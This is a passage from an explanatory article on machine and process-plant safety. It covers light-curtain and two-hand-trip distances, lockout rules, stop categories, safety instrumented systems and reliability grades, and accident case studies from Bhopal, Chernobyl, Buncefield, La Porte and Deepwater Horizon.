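Some older presses cannot use a light curtain this way because their clutch, once engaged, carries the crankshaft through a full revolution. One solution is a two-hand trip, a pair of buttons that the operator must press together, far enough from the die that neither hand can reach it before it closes. This protects only the person pressing the buttons. The die takes longest to close when the clutch has just missed an engaging point, because the crankshaft can't start the half revolution that closes the die until the clutch reaches the next one. OSHA therefore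 calculates the closing time by adding one half to one divided by the number of engaging points, then multiplying the sum by the time for one revolution. A press that turns once a second and has one engaging point needs 1.5 seconds, so the buttons must be 94.5 inches (2.4 metres) from the die. With four engaging points, the distance halves.

For these distances, the ISO standard considers only people aged 14 and over, and leaves out anyone who runs, jumps or falls towards the machine. Once a person has stepped through a light curtain, they can stand behind it without interrupting any beam. The standard therefore calls for extra measures to prevent a restart while someone is inside. Where nothing detects a person there, the reset button must be out of reach from inside.

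### Stop categories and the reset

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. Perez quotes its definition of category 0 as "stopping by immediate removal of power". A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control, then removes the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on and may not be used as an emergency stop.

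A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, is probably safer for a small drill, because the drill stops almost at once and little can go wrong. A heavy lathe chuck coasts when the power is cut, but a category 1 stop can use the motor to brake it. That braking depends on the motor drive, however, which may be the part that has failed. ISO lets the designer choose the stop category, the rate of deceleration and any shutdown sequence, provided the stop creates no additional hazards.

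An emergency stop button latches when pressed, and someone must release it by hand to reset it, which means returning to the place where a person saw danger. OSHA (2013) also requires manual resetting on mills and calenders, which squeeze material between rollers. It measures their stopping distance as the inches of roller surface that pass after someone operates the emergency device. This is a useful measure because each inch the rollers turn can pull a trapped hand an inch further in.

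The light curtain calculation also shows why an emergency stop button cannot replace a guard. Suppose a colleague needs one second to see a hand moving towards the die and hit the button. At 1.6 metres per second, the hand travels 1.6 metres before the machine begins to stop. The button can still limit an injury or prevent a second one, so it belongs on the machine as well. ISO does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk.

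### One lock for each worker

OSHA's lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, covers servicing and maintenance. It also applies during normal production if a worker has to remove or bypass a guard, or reach into the area where the machine does its work. The rule exempts minor adjustments that are "routine, repetitive, and integral" to production, provided other measures protect the worker. This exemption is reasonable but open to dispute, because a jam that recurs every hour can easily seem routine.

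The lockout rule sets the order of the steps, from shutdown and isolation to the release of stored energy and the final check. Before the shutdown, the authorised worker must know what kinds of energy the machine contains and how to control them. If the machine has several isolators, each one needs a lock. If stored energy could build up again, the checks must continue until the work is finished or the danger has gone.

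A common way to check that the machine is dead is to try the start control once everyone is clear. This catches the mistake of locking the wrong machine's isolator, which a lock alone cannot catch.

When a crew works together, each authorised worker attaches a personal lock. On a large machine with many isolators, the crew can put the keys to all the isolator locks in a lockbox, and each member then puts their own lock on the box. Nobody can get the keys out until every worker has removed their lock. Each worker can therefore physically prevent a restart that could hurt them, without relying on a supervisor to remember who is inside.

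Normally, only the worker who applied a lock may remove it. If that worker has gone home, the employer may have the lock removed, but must first verify that the worker is not on the premises and make all reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows the lock was removed before they return to work. The rule also requires a procedure for shift changes, so that protection passes from the outgoing crew to the incoming one without a gap. Forgotten bypasses often lack this kind of handover.

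If an isolator cannot take a lock, the rule allows a tag that warns people not to operate it. OSHA requires workers to be taught that tags provide no physical restraint and "may evoke a false sense of security". Since January 1990, employers have had to make sure that isolators on new machines can take a lock.

OSHA estimates that proper lockout and tagout prevent 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year in the United States, according to the Texas Department of Insurance. Nobody can count accidents that did not happen, so these figures are best read as an order of magnitude. The United Auto Workers union attributed 83 of 414 deaths among its members between 1973 and 1995 to inadequate control of hazardous energy, mainly failures of lockout. According to the Texas agency, failure to control hazardous energy remains among OSHA's ten most-cited violations, so employers often neglect lockout even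 though it needs little more than padlocks and time.

### When nobody presses the button

Under lockout, only the workers at risk control when a machine restarts. By contrast, anyone in a station may press the button to stop a public escalator, though the button is of little use if nobody presses it.

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a 40-year-old man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. His clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his throat. About 12 people passed him, and the first emergency call came after about 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). A marked stop button was close by. Perez reports that a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The man died ten days later.

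Most of the passers-by used the staircase alongside, but two pulled at the man briefly before moving on. Perez also cites research in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The comparison is loose because a fight is not an accident, but it suggests that unwillingness to help is not the whole explanation. People may not have noticed the button, or may not have known they were allowed to press it.

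After the death, the transit authority, the MBTA, ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this time the rider ahead of her pressed the button. She escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) quotes the authority's reminder that "any member of the public can stop an escalator".

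The campaign may well have helped, but two accidents are too few to tell. In July, the person who pressed the button was riding the same escalator, directly in front of the woman, whereas most of the passers-by in February were on the stairs.

Operators also have a reason to keep such buttons inconspicuous. An emergency stop on an escalator is abrupt and can throw people off their feet. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its buttons because it feared pranksters would use them. According to Perez, it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. For ordinary stops, Washington had a gentler "glide stop", which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches. A gentler emergency stop would make false alarms less dangerous, but the steps would also keep moving for longer while someone is caught in them.

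Training and clear authority do not solve the problem either. Airline pilots must abandon a landing and climb away (a "go-around") if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that found that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. Pilots know the rule and are able to follow it, but most of the unstable approaches they continue presumably end in a normal landing, which makes the next one look acceptable too. Perez writes that aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

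## Automatic shutdown of process plants and reactors

Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have equipment that shuts the process down when a measurement passes a set limit, rather than only warning operators and waiting for them to decide. Its designers have to know what the process will do after the stop, because stopping the machinery doesn't remove the danger and can even create it.

### Why a plant cannot simply be switched off

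Unlike a lathe, which is safe once its spindle stops, a refinery or chemical reactor still holds hot, pressurised or reactive material after it shuts down. Its pumps, coolers and stirrers may be all that keeps this material under control. Perez points out that cutting the power or closing a valve without regard to the state of the process can cause the accident the shutdown is meant to prevent.

Many chemical reactions give off heat, and heat speeds them up. As a rule of thumb, a reaction's speed doubles with every 10°C rise, while the heat removed by a cooling jacket grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the vessel and the cooling water. If a vessel cooled by water at 20°C warms from 80°C to 100°C, the jacket removes a third more heat, but the reaction produces about four times as much. Above some temperature, the jacket can't remove heat as fast as the reaction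 produces it, and the reaction runs away until the ingredients are used up or the vessel bursts. The reaction also continues if a power cut stops the cooling pump and the stirrer.

In July 1976, workers at a plant near Seveso, Italy, halted an unfinished batch and left it for the weekend with the stirrer off. Hours later, heat remaining in the vessel set off a runaway reaction, and a cloud containing highly toxic dioxin escaped over the surrounding towns.

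The safe position for a valve when power fails depends on what the valve controls. A fuel valve should close, but a cooling-water valve should usually open. The order of shutdown steps also matters. In a furnace that heats oil flowing through tubes, the fuel has to be shut off before the oil stops flowing, or the tubes overheat.

### Decay heat and the scram

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction has ended. Splitting uranium atoms leaves radioactive fragments, and their decay releases heat that no control device can switch off. The Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this heat at roughly 7% of the previous power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. A reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat therefore still produces about 70 megawatts just after shutdown. A power station that sells 1,000 megawatts of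 electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat while running.

Other sources give slightly different figures. Touran (2011) has 6–7% at shutdown and less than 1% within a day, while the training text *Reactor Operation* has 5–6% at shutdown and about 1% within an hour. The exact value depends on how long the reactor has run. A common approximation is

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

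where P₀ is the power before shutdown, t the seconds since shutdown and T the seconds of operation before it. After a year of steady running, this gives 1.1% at one hour, 0.5% at one day and still 0.14% after a month. For the 1,000-megawatt reactor, the heat after an hour is about 11 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 15 tonnes of water an hour. If nothing removes the heat, *Calculation of Decay Heat* warns, the fuel will eventually melt. Spent fuel needs cooling even after it has left the reactor.

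Engineers call the rapid shutdown of a reactor a scram. Instruments continuously measure the rate of fission and the temperature, pressure and flow of the coolant, with several separate channels for each important quantity. When readings on enough channels pass their limit, the protection logic opens circuit breakers. In most pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, those breakers feed electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core. Without current, the magnets release the rods, which drop into the core within a few seconds. The rods absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going, so the reaction dies away. Operators can also start a scram by hand.

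A power failure releases the rods just as a scram signal does, so this part of the design is fail-safe. In boiling-water reactors the rods enter from below, against gravity, so pressure stored in tanks drives them upwards. *Reactor Operation* describes the usual allowance for a jammed rod, the stuck rod criterion, which requires the remaining rods to be able to shut the reactor down. The rods must also reduce the reaction from the moment they move, which they did not do at Chernobyl.

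A successful scram ends the chain reaction but does not make the plant safe, because pumps must still remove the decay heat, and most designs need electricity for that. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three running reactors scrammed correctly after the earthquake. The tsunami then flooded the emergency generators, cooling failed, and all three cores melted.

### The safety instrumented system and the layers around it

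Chemical plants have several layers of protection, and the safety instrumented system is one of them. For example, a vessel might normally run at 10 bar, ten times atmospheric pressure, with the ordinary control system adjusting the feed to keep it there. If the pressure reaches 12 bar, an alarm sounds and an operator should intervene. At 14 bar, the safety instrumented system stops the feed. At 16 bar, a relief valve opens mechanically. If the vessel still leaks, walls and drains limit the damage, and an emergency plan covers any remaining danger.

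In the safety instrumented system, a sensor converts the pressure into an electrical signal. A dedicated controller, the logic solver, compares the signal with the limit. At 14 bar it cuts the current to a small solenoid valve, which lets compressed air out of the actuator on the main shutdown valve. That air was holding the main valve open against a spring, so the spring closes the valve and the feed stops. A broken wire, a dead power supply or a burst air hose has the same result. Perez notes that this arrangement is the dominant practice in industry but that the standard does not require it.

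The feed normally stays off until an operator resets the system. Restarting can be as risky as stopping. The main US rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires written procedures for restarting after an emergency shutdown.

Engineers estimate the combined protection of the layers by multiplying the frequency of a fault by the probability that each layer fails to stop it. Suppose a fault that raises the pressure occurs once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten, and the safety instrumented system and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. The vessel would then burst once in a million years on average. Nobody can check this figure by observation, and it is valid only if the layers fail independently.

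If the alarm and the automatic shutdown share a pressure sensor, and that sensor causes half of the shutdown's failures, then the operator gets no alarm in those cases, and the estimate worsens from once in a million years to about once in 180,000. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* therefore requires protection layers to be independent of each other and of whatever started the problem. Refineries must also use failure data, from their own site if they have it, to justify the risk reduction they claim for each safeguard. The same rule ranks automatic shutdown below passive safeguards such as a wall around a tank, and well below eliminating the hazardous substance.

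### How the standards grade reliability

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. Both grade a safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL. For protection that has to act no more than once a year, the grade depends on the average probability of failure on demand:

| Grade | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
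|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For functions that act more often or continuously, the standards count dangerous failures per hour instead. To earn the grade, a system must also meet requirements for redundancy and for how engineers specify, program and maintain it. Programming mistakes don't have a failure rate in the sense that worn valves do.

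The faults that matter most here are the hidden ones that would prevent a shutdown, which engineers call dangerous undetected failures. Suppose they occur at a rate λ of 2 per million hours, and the plant tests the system once a year, so the interval T is 8,760 hours. Straight after a test, the chance that the system has failed is close to zero. It then rises steadily to λT, or about 0.0175, just before the next test. The average is half of that:

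λT / 2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

The system therefore fails on about one demand in 114 and falls just inside SIL 2. Testing every six months would halve this probability, and testing every two years would double it and put the system in SIL 1.

Now suppose the plant bypasses the system for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, to repair and calibrate instruments. During those hours it is certain not to act, so the average becomes

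0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.019

The protection now fails on one demand in 54, about twice as often as before, and has dropped from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Less than four days of bypass adds more to the probability of failure than all the year's hidden faults. In this example, the protection was already so close to the SIL 2 limit that eleven hours of bypass a year would be enough to drop it to SIL 1.

Even 0.019 is too low if trouble is more likely during the bypass, as it often is, because plants suspend protections for repairs, start-ups and unusual operations. If one demand in ten falls within those 88 hours, the system fails on nearly 11% of demands, too many to qualify for any grade. A person who watches the pressure during the bypass, ready to stop the feed, can replace part of the lost protection.

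The calculation also assumes that the proof test finds every fault. A test that checks the electronics without moving the main valve will miss a stuck valve. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the dangerous faults, and those faults stay hidden for the system's fifteen-year life, the average probability of failure over that time is 0.021, slightly worse than with the bypass. US law requires companies to test emergency shutdown systems and interlocks and to record the date, the result and the tester's name. It leaves the interval between tests to manufacturers' recommendations, good engineering practice and experience, and sets no target for the probability of failure.

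### Two out of three

If a plant relies on a single pressure sensor, that sensor can prevent a needed shutdown by reading too low or cause an unnecessary one by reading too high. With two-out-of-three voting, three sensors measure the same pressure, and the logic shuts the plant down when any two read above the limit, so one faulty sensor can't cause either error. Technicians can also test one sensor at a time while the other two keep monitoring the pressure, which avoids some bypasses.

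Suppose each sensor has the dangerous failure rate used above and also gives a false alarm once in ten years, with technicians repairing the fault within a day. A missed stop requires two failed sensors, and there are three possible pairs, so the chance of missing a stop at time t after a test is about 3(λt)². Averaged over the test interval, the chance is (λT)², or 0.0003. The table compares other arrangements, first with fully independent failures and then with one dangerous failure in ten disabling all the sensors at once.

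| Arrangement | Missed stops per demand, independent | Missed stops per demand, 10% common cause | Needless stops, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | Once in 10 years |
| Two sensors, either can stop | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | Once in 5 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.0175 | 0.0166 | Once in 18,000 years |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0011 | Once in 6,000 years |

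With two sensors, the designer has to choose which error to reduce. If either sensor can stop the plant, missed stops become rare but needless ones double. If both must agree, needless stops nearly disappear but missed stops double. The third sensor reduces both errors, though it allows slightly more missed stops than the most cautious arrangement.

Common-cause failures remove much of this gain. Two-out-of-three voting misses nearly thirty times fewer stops than a single sensor if failures are independent, but only about eight times fewer if 10% of failures have a common cause. Adding more sensors would not help much, because shared failures alone add 0.0009 to the probability of missing a stop, however many sensors there are. Similarly, if one false alarm in ten affects all the sensors, the plant stops needlessly about once a century, rather than once every 6,000 years as in the table,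 which assumes that false alarms are independent.

Shared failures usually have ordinary causes. One technician may calibrate all three sensors against the same faulty gauge, or the three may connect to the vessel through one small pipe that freezes or clogs. Sensors that run identical software also share its mistakes. Plants therefore use separate connections, different makes of sensor and different days for calibration. The 10% is a cautious assumption, and engineers often use a few per cent, but shared failures are rare enough that most plants have little data of their own to check either figure.

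Voting among sensors does not help if the shutdown valve sticks. If the valve fails on one demand in 200, the whole system fails at least that often, however good the sensors are. These failure rates do not account for attacks on the safety controller.

### Who may order a stop

Anyone may stop an escalator, but US law treats stopping a chemical plant as skilled work, because a badly executed shutdown can cause an accident. Companies must specify in writing when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign responsibility for it to "qualified operators". Other employees have a narrower federal right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. The Supreme Court upheld this right in 1980 in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*. Perez observes that the person best placed to notice a hazard may therefore have no power to stop the process that causes it.

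A fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012 endangered 19 workers, and about 15,000 residents sought medical attention. According to a legislative analysis reproduced by CalMatters, workers had warned of the type of corrosion that caused the fire, and some had written industry papers on it, but managers largely ignored them.

A refinery rule that California adopted in 2017 gives every employee, including contractors' employees, the authority to refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious harm. Any employee may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down partly or completely, and that operator has the authority to do so. The company must document each recommendation and shutdown. Workers can report hazards anonymously, and the company must answer in writing within thirty days.

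Under the rule, most workers can only recommend shutting down a process, though its supporters sometimes suggest that it goes further. *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026), from the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, quotes a United Steelworkers statement that lists among the workers' rights the ability to shut down a process when they see dangerous conditions. The compromise is defensible where an abrupt stop is dangerous. The written record makes a recommendation harder to ignore, but the rule would not have forced Chevron's managers to act.

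The oil industry's association sued over the rule in 2019. Under a 2024 settlement, the state proposed amendments that, according to the Senate committee, concerned definitions, hazard analysis and how employees take part in safety work. The association objected to the participation clauses mainly because they let unions choose the workers' representatives. It did not single out the authority to stop. LAist's *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* reports that the state's environmental agency had already amended its own refinery rules.

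A bill to write the 2017 rights into statute passed the state Senate by 30 votes to 9, but on 31 August 2026 the Assembly moved it to the inactive file. Gruenberg (2026) reports in a labour newspaper article, *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant ‘safety’ plans*, that the state's safety standards board then rejected the industry's looser version. The industry association had reserved the option to return to court if the amendments failed.

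Giving operators authority also protects people only if the operators are qualified. California's rule defines qualified operators by the training they have completed. In November 2026 the state fined Marathon over its Martinez refinery, where the company had barred its regular workers during a labour dispute and had not properly trained all their replacements (Gross, 2026, *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations*).

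Public officials must follow their own procedures to shut down a plant. Perez explains that a federal safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close a plant. The Secretary of Labor must ask a court for an order, which must allow operations to end "in a safe and orderly manner". The federal environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order for up to sixty days when suing in time is impractical. European Union law requires member states to prohibit the operation of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

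### La Porte, 2014

This authority is useless if the people who hold it don't know there is an emergency. On 15 November 2014, a DuPont insecticide plant at La Porte, Texas, released about 24,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic and flammable chemical that smells of rotten cabbage. Four workers died. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the accident in *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019).

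The chain of events began that spring, when workers doing maintenance connected an air line directly to a water valve to hold it open while they cleaned a tank. This bypassed the interlock that should have closed the valve. Nobody removed the air line afterwards, and DuPont's procedures did not require anyone to check before the plant restarted. In November, water flowed through the valve and diluted a raw material, which forced the unit to shut down. The release occurred during that shutdown, so the bypass contributed to it only indirectly.

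While the unit was down, water also got into the methyl mercaptan pipe and, in the cold weather, formed an ice-like plug. Workers ran hot water over the pipe to clear it. Because the chemical would expand as it warmed, they opened valves to a waste gas pipe, without realising that this gave the liquid a path into a closed building. Small releases during the work set off 32 gas alarms in 17 hours, and operators came to associate the alarms with the repair.

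Early on Saturday the plug dissolved, and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into the waste gas pipe. At 2:51 a.m. high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room. Condensate had long collected in the pipe, and staff, who believed it was mostly water, had often drained it by hand to relieve the pressure. The shift supervisor and an operator each went to the building, probably to drain it again. Between 3:01 and 3:13 someone, most likely the supervisor, opened the drain valves, and the chemical poured out and vaporised.

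Three gas detectors in the building triggered alarms between 3:24 and 3:26. The control room operator acknowledged the alarms but was concentrating on the high pressure, and later did not remember them. A small leak and a lethal one would have looked much the same on the screen, because the detectors' scale ended at 25 parts per million, which was also the alarm level. That level was two and a half times the legal exposure limit for workers.

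At about 3:30 the operator inside called for help by radio. Three colleagues ran in without breathing equipment, and one of them died. The dead man's brother followed with escape respirators and saved another worker by putting one on him. He then put one on his brother too, but died from the gas before he could connect his own mask to its air tank. The building had no automatic lights or sirens to warn people outside. Such a warning would probably have come too late for the supervisor, but might well have kept the two brothers from going in unprotected.

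The gas alarms did not stop the pump that was feeding the leak. Staff switched it off at 6:02, about three hours after the release began, and closed the storage tank's emergency isolation valve at 10:07. The control system's data showed that the tank was steadily losing liquid, but nobody analysed them in the first hours. The supervisor, whose job was to find the source of a leak, was dead, and no one on the shift had been named to substitute. The control room operator could have checked the data, but spent about an hour and a half drawing floor plans for the rescue team because the plant had none.

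## Disasters in which protection was off, 1984 to 2010

The forgotten bypass at La Porte contributed only indirectly to the deaths there. In four larger accidents, at Bhopal, Chernobyl, Buncefield and on the Deepwater Horizon, investigators found that several protections were switched off or unable to work on the night. One of them would almost certainly have prevented the disaster had it been working, but others were too small for the job or had little to do with the outcome.

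### Bhopal, 1984

The Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide made pesticides in Bhopal from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and gives off heat when it reacts with water. Late on 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of MIC. The reaction ran out of control, the relief valve opened, and most of the tank's contents escaped over the city in about two hours. The state government later confirmed 3,787 deaths, but other estimates are several times higher.

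The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the stored MIC near 0°C, but managers had shut it down in June, and staff had drained its coolant for use elsewhere. The liquid had since warmed to between 15 and 20°C, which was above the setting of the tank's temperature alarm and made the alarm useless. A scrubber, a tower in which caustic soda neutralises escaping gas, had been on standby since the plant stopped making MIC in October. A flare could have burned some of the gas, but workers had disconnected it to replace a corroded pipe.

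The danger at Bhopal came from the methyl isocyanate (MIC) in storage, which remained after production stopped, so the plant still needed its scrubber even though putting it on standby may seem reasonable.

People dispute whether the scrubber and flare could have coped. Their designers had small releases in mind, and a widely repeated estimate is that the flare could have burned only about a quarter of the gas. Union Carbide, which blames sabotage by an employee, has argued that nobody designed the safety systems for a reaction of this size because so much water could not have entered the tank by accident. Scientists working for the Indian government had already criticised the plant in 1985 for storing so much MIC in such large tanks with no way to dispose of it quickly if it became unstable. The two sides disagree about who was at fault, but both positions imply that the scrubber and flare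 were too small. Even if sabotage did happen, it would not explain why all three protections were out of service.

Refrigeration, by contrast, would have acted before the reaction ran away. As a rule of thumb, MIC starts to react about four times as fast at 20°C as at 0°C. A cold tank would probably not have absorbed all the heat from the reaction with that much water, but it would have given the operators more time and a working alarm. Critics of the company say the unit was switched off to cut costs at a plant that was losing money.

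### Chernobyl, 1986

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing a safety measure that used a turbine cut off from its steam to power the cooling pumps while it slowed down. During the test, a power surge destroyed the reactor. Two workers died that night and 28 more people died of acute radiation syndrome within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

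That August, Soviet experts presented their explanation in Vienna. In *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences*, Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues (1986) said the prime cause was "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules" by the staff, and listed six violations. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), accepted this account at first. It revised its view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), known as INSAG-7, after two Soviet committees had re-examined the evidence.

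| What the operators did | Consequence, according to the 1986 account | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the emergency core cooling | Lost a chance to limit the accident | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown on loss of both turbines | Lost the automatic shutdown | The rules required this at low power, and a shutdown then might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
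| Blocked protection based on steam pressure and water level | Lost protection based on these readings | Water-level protection still worked at a lower setting, and the change would not have affected the accident |
| Ran all eight main pumps | Brought the cooling water close to boiling | No rule forbade it, though some pumps exceeded their flow limits |
| Ran the test at far too low a power | Made the reactor hard to control | No rule forbade low power, but the staff should have stopped the test |
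| Left too few control rods in the core | Made the emergency shutdown ineffective | A real violation, and more dangerous than the operators knew |

The protections the crew had switched off would have made little or no difference. The emergency shutdown was still available, and using it probably made the accident worse.

The cause was the control rods. In this type of reactor, water absorbs some neutrons and graphite absorbs very few. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below its absorbing section. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod began to descend, the graphite displaced this water, so the reaction in the lower part of the core briefly grew stronger. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Boiling made things worse because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. In the state the reactor had reached,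 a rise in power produced more steam, which raised the power further.

The graphite would have been much less dangerous if enough rods had already been partly inserted. But the reactor had run at half power for hours and then dropped almost to zero, which let xenon, a strong neutron absorber, build up in the fuel. The operators had withdrawn nearly every rod to keep the reactor going. At 1:23:40 the shift foreman ordered the emergency shutdown. Abagyan and colleagues calculated that the power rose from about 200 megawatts to more than 530 within three seconds. INSAG thought the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor", though it left open what had started the surge.

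Engineers had discovered the flaw in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and announced design changes, but never made them. The plants also did not adopt his recommended limits on withdrawing rods. According to INSAG, many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The Soviet account of 1986 announced that rods would in future stop 1.2 metres inside the core, and that this would prevent the reaction from growing as they moved down, but it did not list the flaw among the causes of the accident.

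INSAG still called the operators' on-the-spot changes to the test reprehensible, and it took the eleven hours of running at half power without emergency cooling as a sign of a poor attitude to safety. The sources conflict on how much the crew knew. Abagyan and colleagues wrote that about a minute before the shutdown an operator saw a printout showing that there were too few rods in the core to continue. INSAG considered it likely that the operator did not know the figure during the critical part of the test. The computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation and had become unreliable that night. The operators had also learned to treat the minimum number of rods as an aid to steering the reactor, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

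Blaming the crew also suited Western nuclear experts, who endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error while they reassured the public about their own reactors, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who went to prison for his part in the test, later argued in the same magazine that even INSAG-7 was wrong about the cooling water. He had an obvious interest in the matter, but his objection doesn't concern the flaw in the rods.

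### Buncefield, 2005

Buncefield was a fuel depot north of London. Early on Sunday, 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 and formed a cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded. More than 40 people were injured, but no one died, and the fire burned for five days. Britain's safety and environmental regulators, acting jointly as the Competent Authority, published the official account of the causes, *Buncefield*, in 2011 after the criminal trials.

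The tank's gauge showed the level in the control room and sounded alarms as the tank filled. A separate high-level switch was supposed to close the incoming pipelines automatically. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck at a reading below the alarm levels, so its alarms could not sound. The switch did not close the pipelines, and by 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof.

The switch was disabled unintentionally. Its manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had given it a lever so that technicians could test it. This was a sensible aim, since the depot's original switches could not be checked, according to the European Commission Joint Research Centre. But the same model could also detect low levels, and one lever position was only for that use. In that position, a switch meant to detect high levels did not work. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the working position.

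TAV did not explain this to Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. The depot's staff did not know what it was for either. After each periodic test, the lever could be left in the position that disabled the switch, so the proof test itself could create a hidden fault. TAV later added a pin that keeps the lever out of that position, so the protection no longer depends on anyone knowing what the padlock is for.

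The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves by raising it and letting it settle, and sometimes called Motherwell, but nobody found the cause. The supervisors didn't record the failures consistently, so the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck. The depot had also used another busy petrol tank for at least nine months without a working high-level switch. When a switch is missing for that long, its absence matters far more than how reliable it is when present.

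The control room screen showed a red emergency stop button for closing the tank valves, but it had never been connected, and several supervisors did not know this. They could have stopped the pipeline filling Tank 912 only by telephoning another terminal or using an alarm point on a neighbouring site. They also could not see how fast the petrol was arriving, so they did not know that the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

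Of all the missing protections in these four accidents, the high-level switch would have made the clearest difference, because it would have closed the pipelines before the tank was full and prevented the overflow. The accident is harder to blame on cost-cutting. The amount of fuel passing through the depot had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and supervisors sometimes worked 84 hours in a week, but the judge remarked that the prosecution had not presented cost-cutting as a major feature of its case. He blamed "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety". Motherwell was fined £1,000. In total, five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

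### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig owned by Transocean, was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. The well leaked for 87 days.

Three months later Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the general alarm had been "inhibited". Detectors still reported gas or fire to the control panel but did not set off an alarm throughout the rig. Williams had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion. He was told that managers "did not want people to wake up at 3 a.m." because of false alarms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010).

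Transocean replied that its detectors were in good condition and not bypassed, and that the bridge sounded the general alarm when conditions called for it. It added that repeated false alarms make a rig less safe. That argument has some merit, because people woken needlessly every week may well stop getting up. The trade website gCaptain also pointed out that inhibited detectors still worked but did not trigger the general alarm. The warning therefore depended on a person on the bridge.

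The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that the crew broke their own procedures by failing to sound the general alarm after two gas detectors had gone off. An automatic alarm might have given people in the cabins a little more warning, but it would probably not have saved the drilling crew, who already knew they were losing control of the well.

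The design had a more important gap. Gas detectors in the engine rooms' air inlets raised an alarm on the bridge but did not stop the engines or close the vents. The officer on watch saw several gas alarms and had the shutdown controls within reach, but had no training or procedure for using them. When someone in the engine control room called to ask what was happening, the officer did not mention the gas.

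The Coast Guard concluded that shutting down the engines immediately might have avoided or delayed the explosion in the engine area. It also acknowledged that the engines powered the thrusters holding the rig over the well, and that without them the rig could have drifted and damaged the pipe connecting it to the well. But the first explosion was on the drill floor, and the Coast Guard believed that the crew there died in the initial blasts. Transocean's investigators considered ignition of the gas inevitable, MarineLink reported. Transocean had reason to prefer that conclusion, though the volume of gas makes it plausible.

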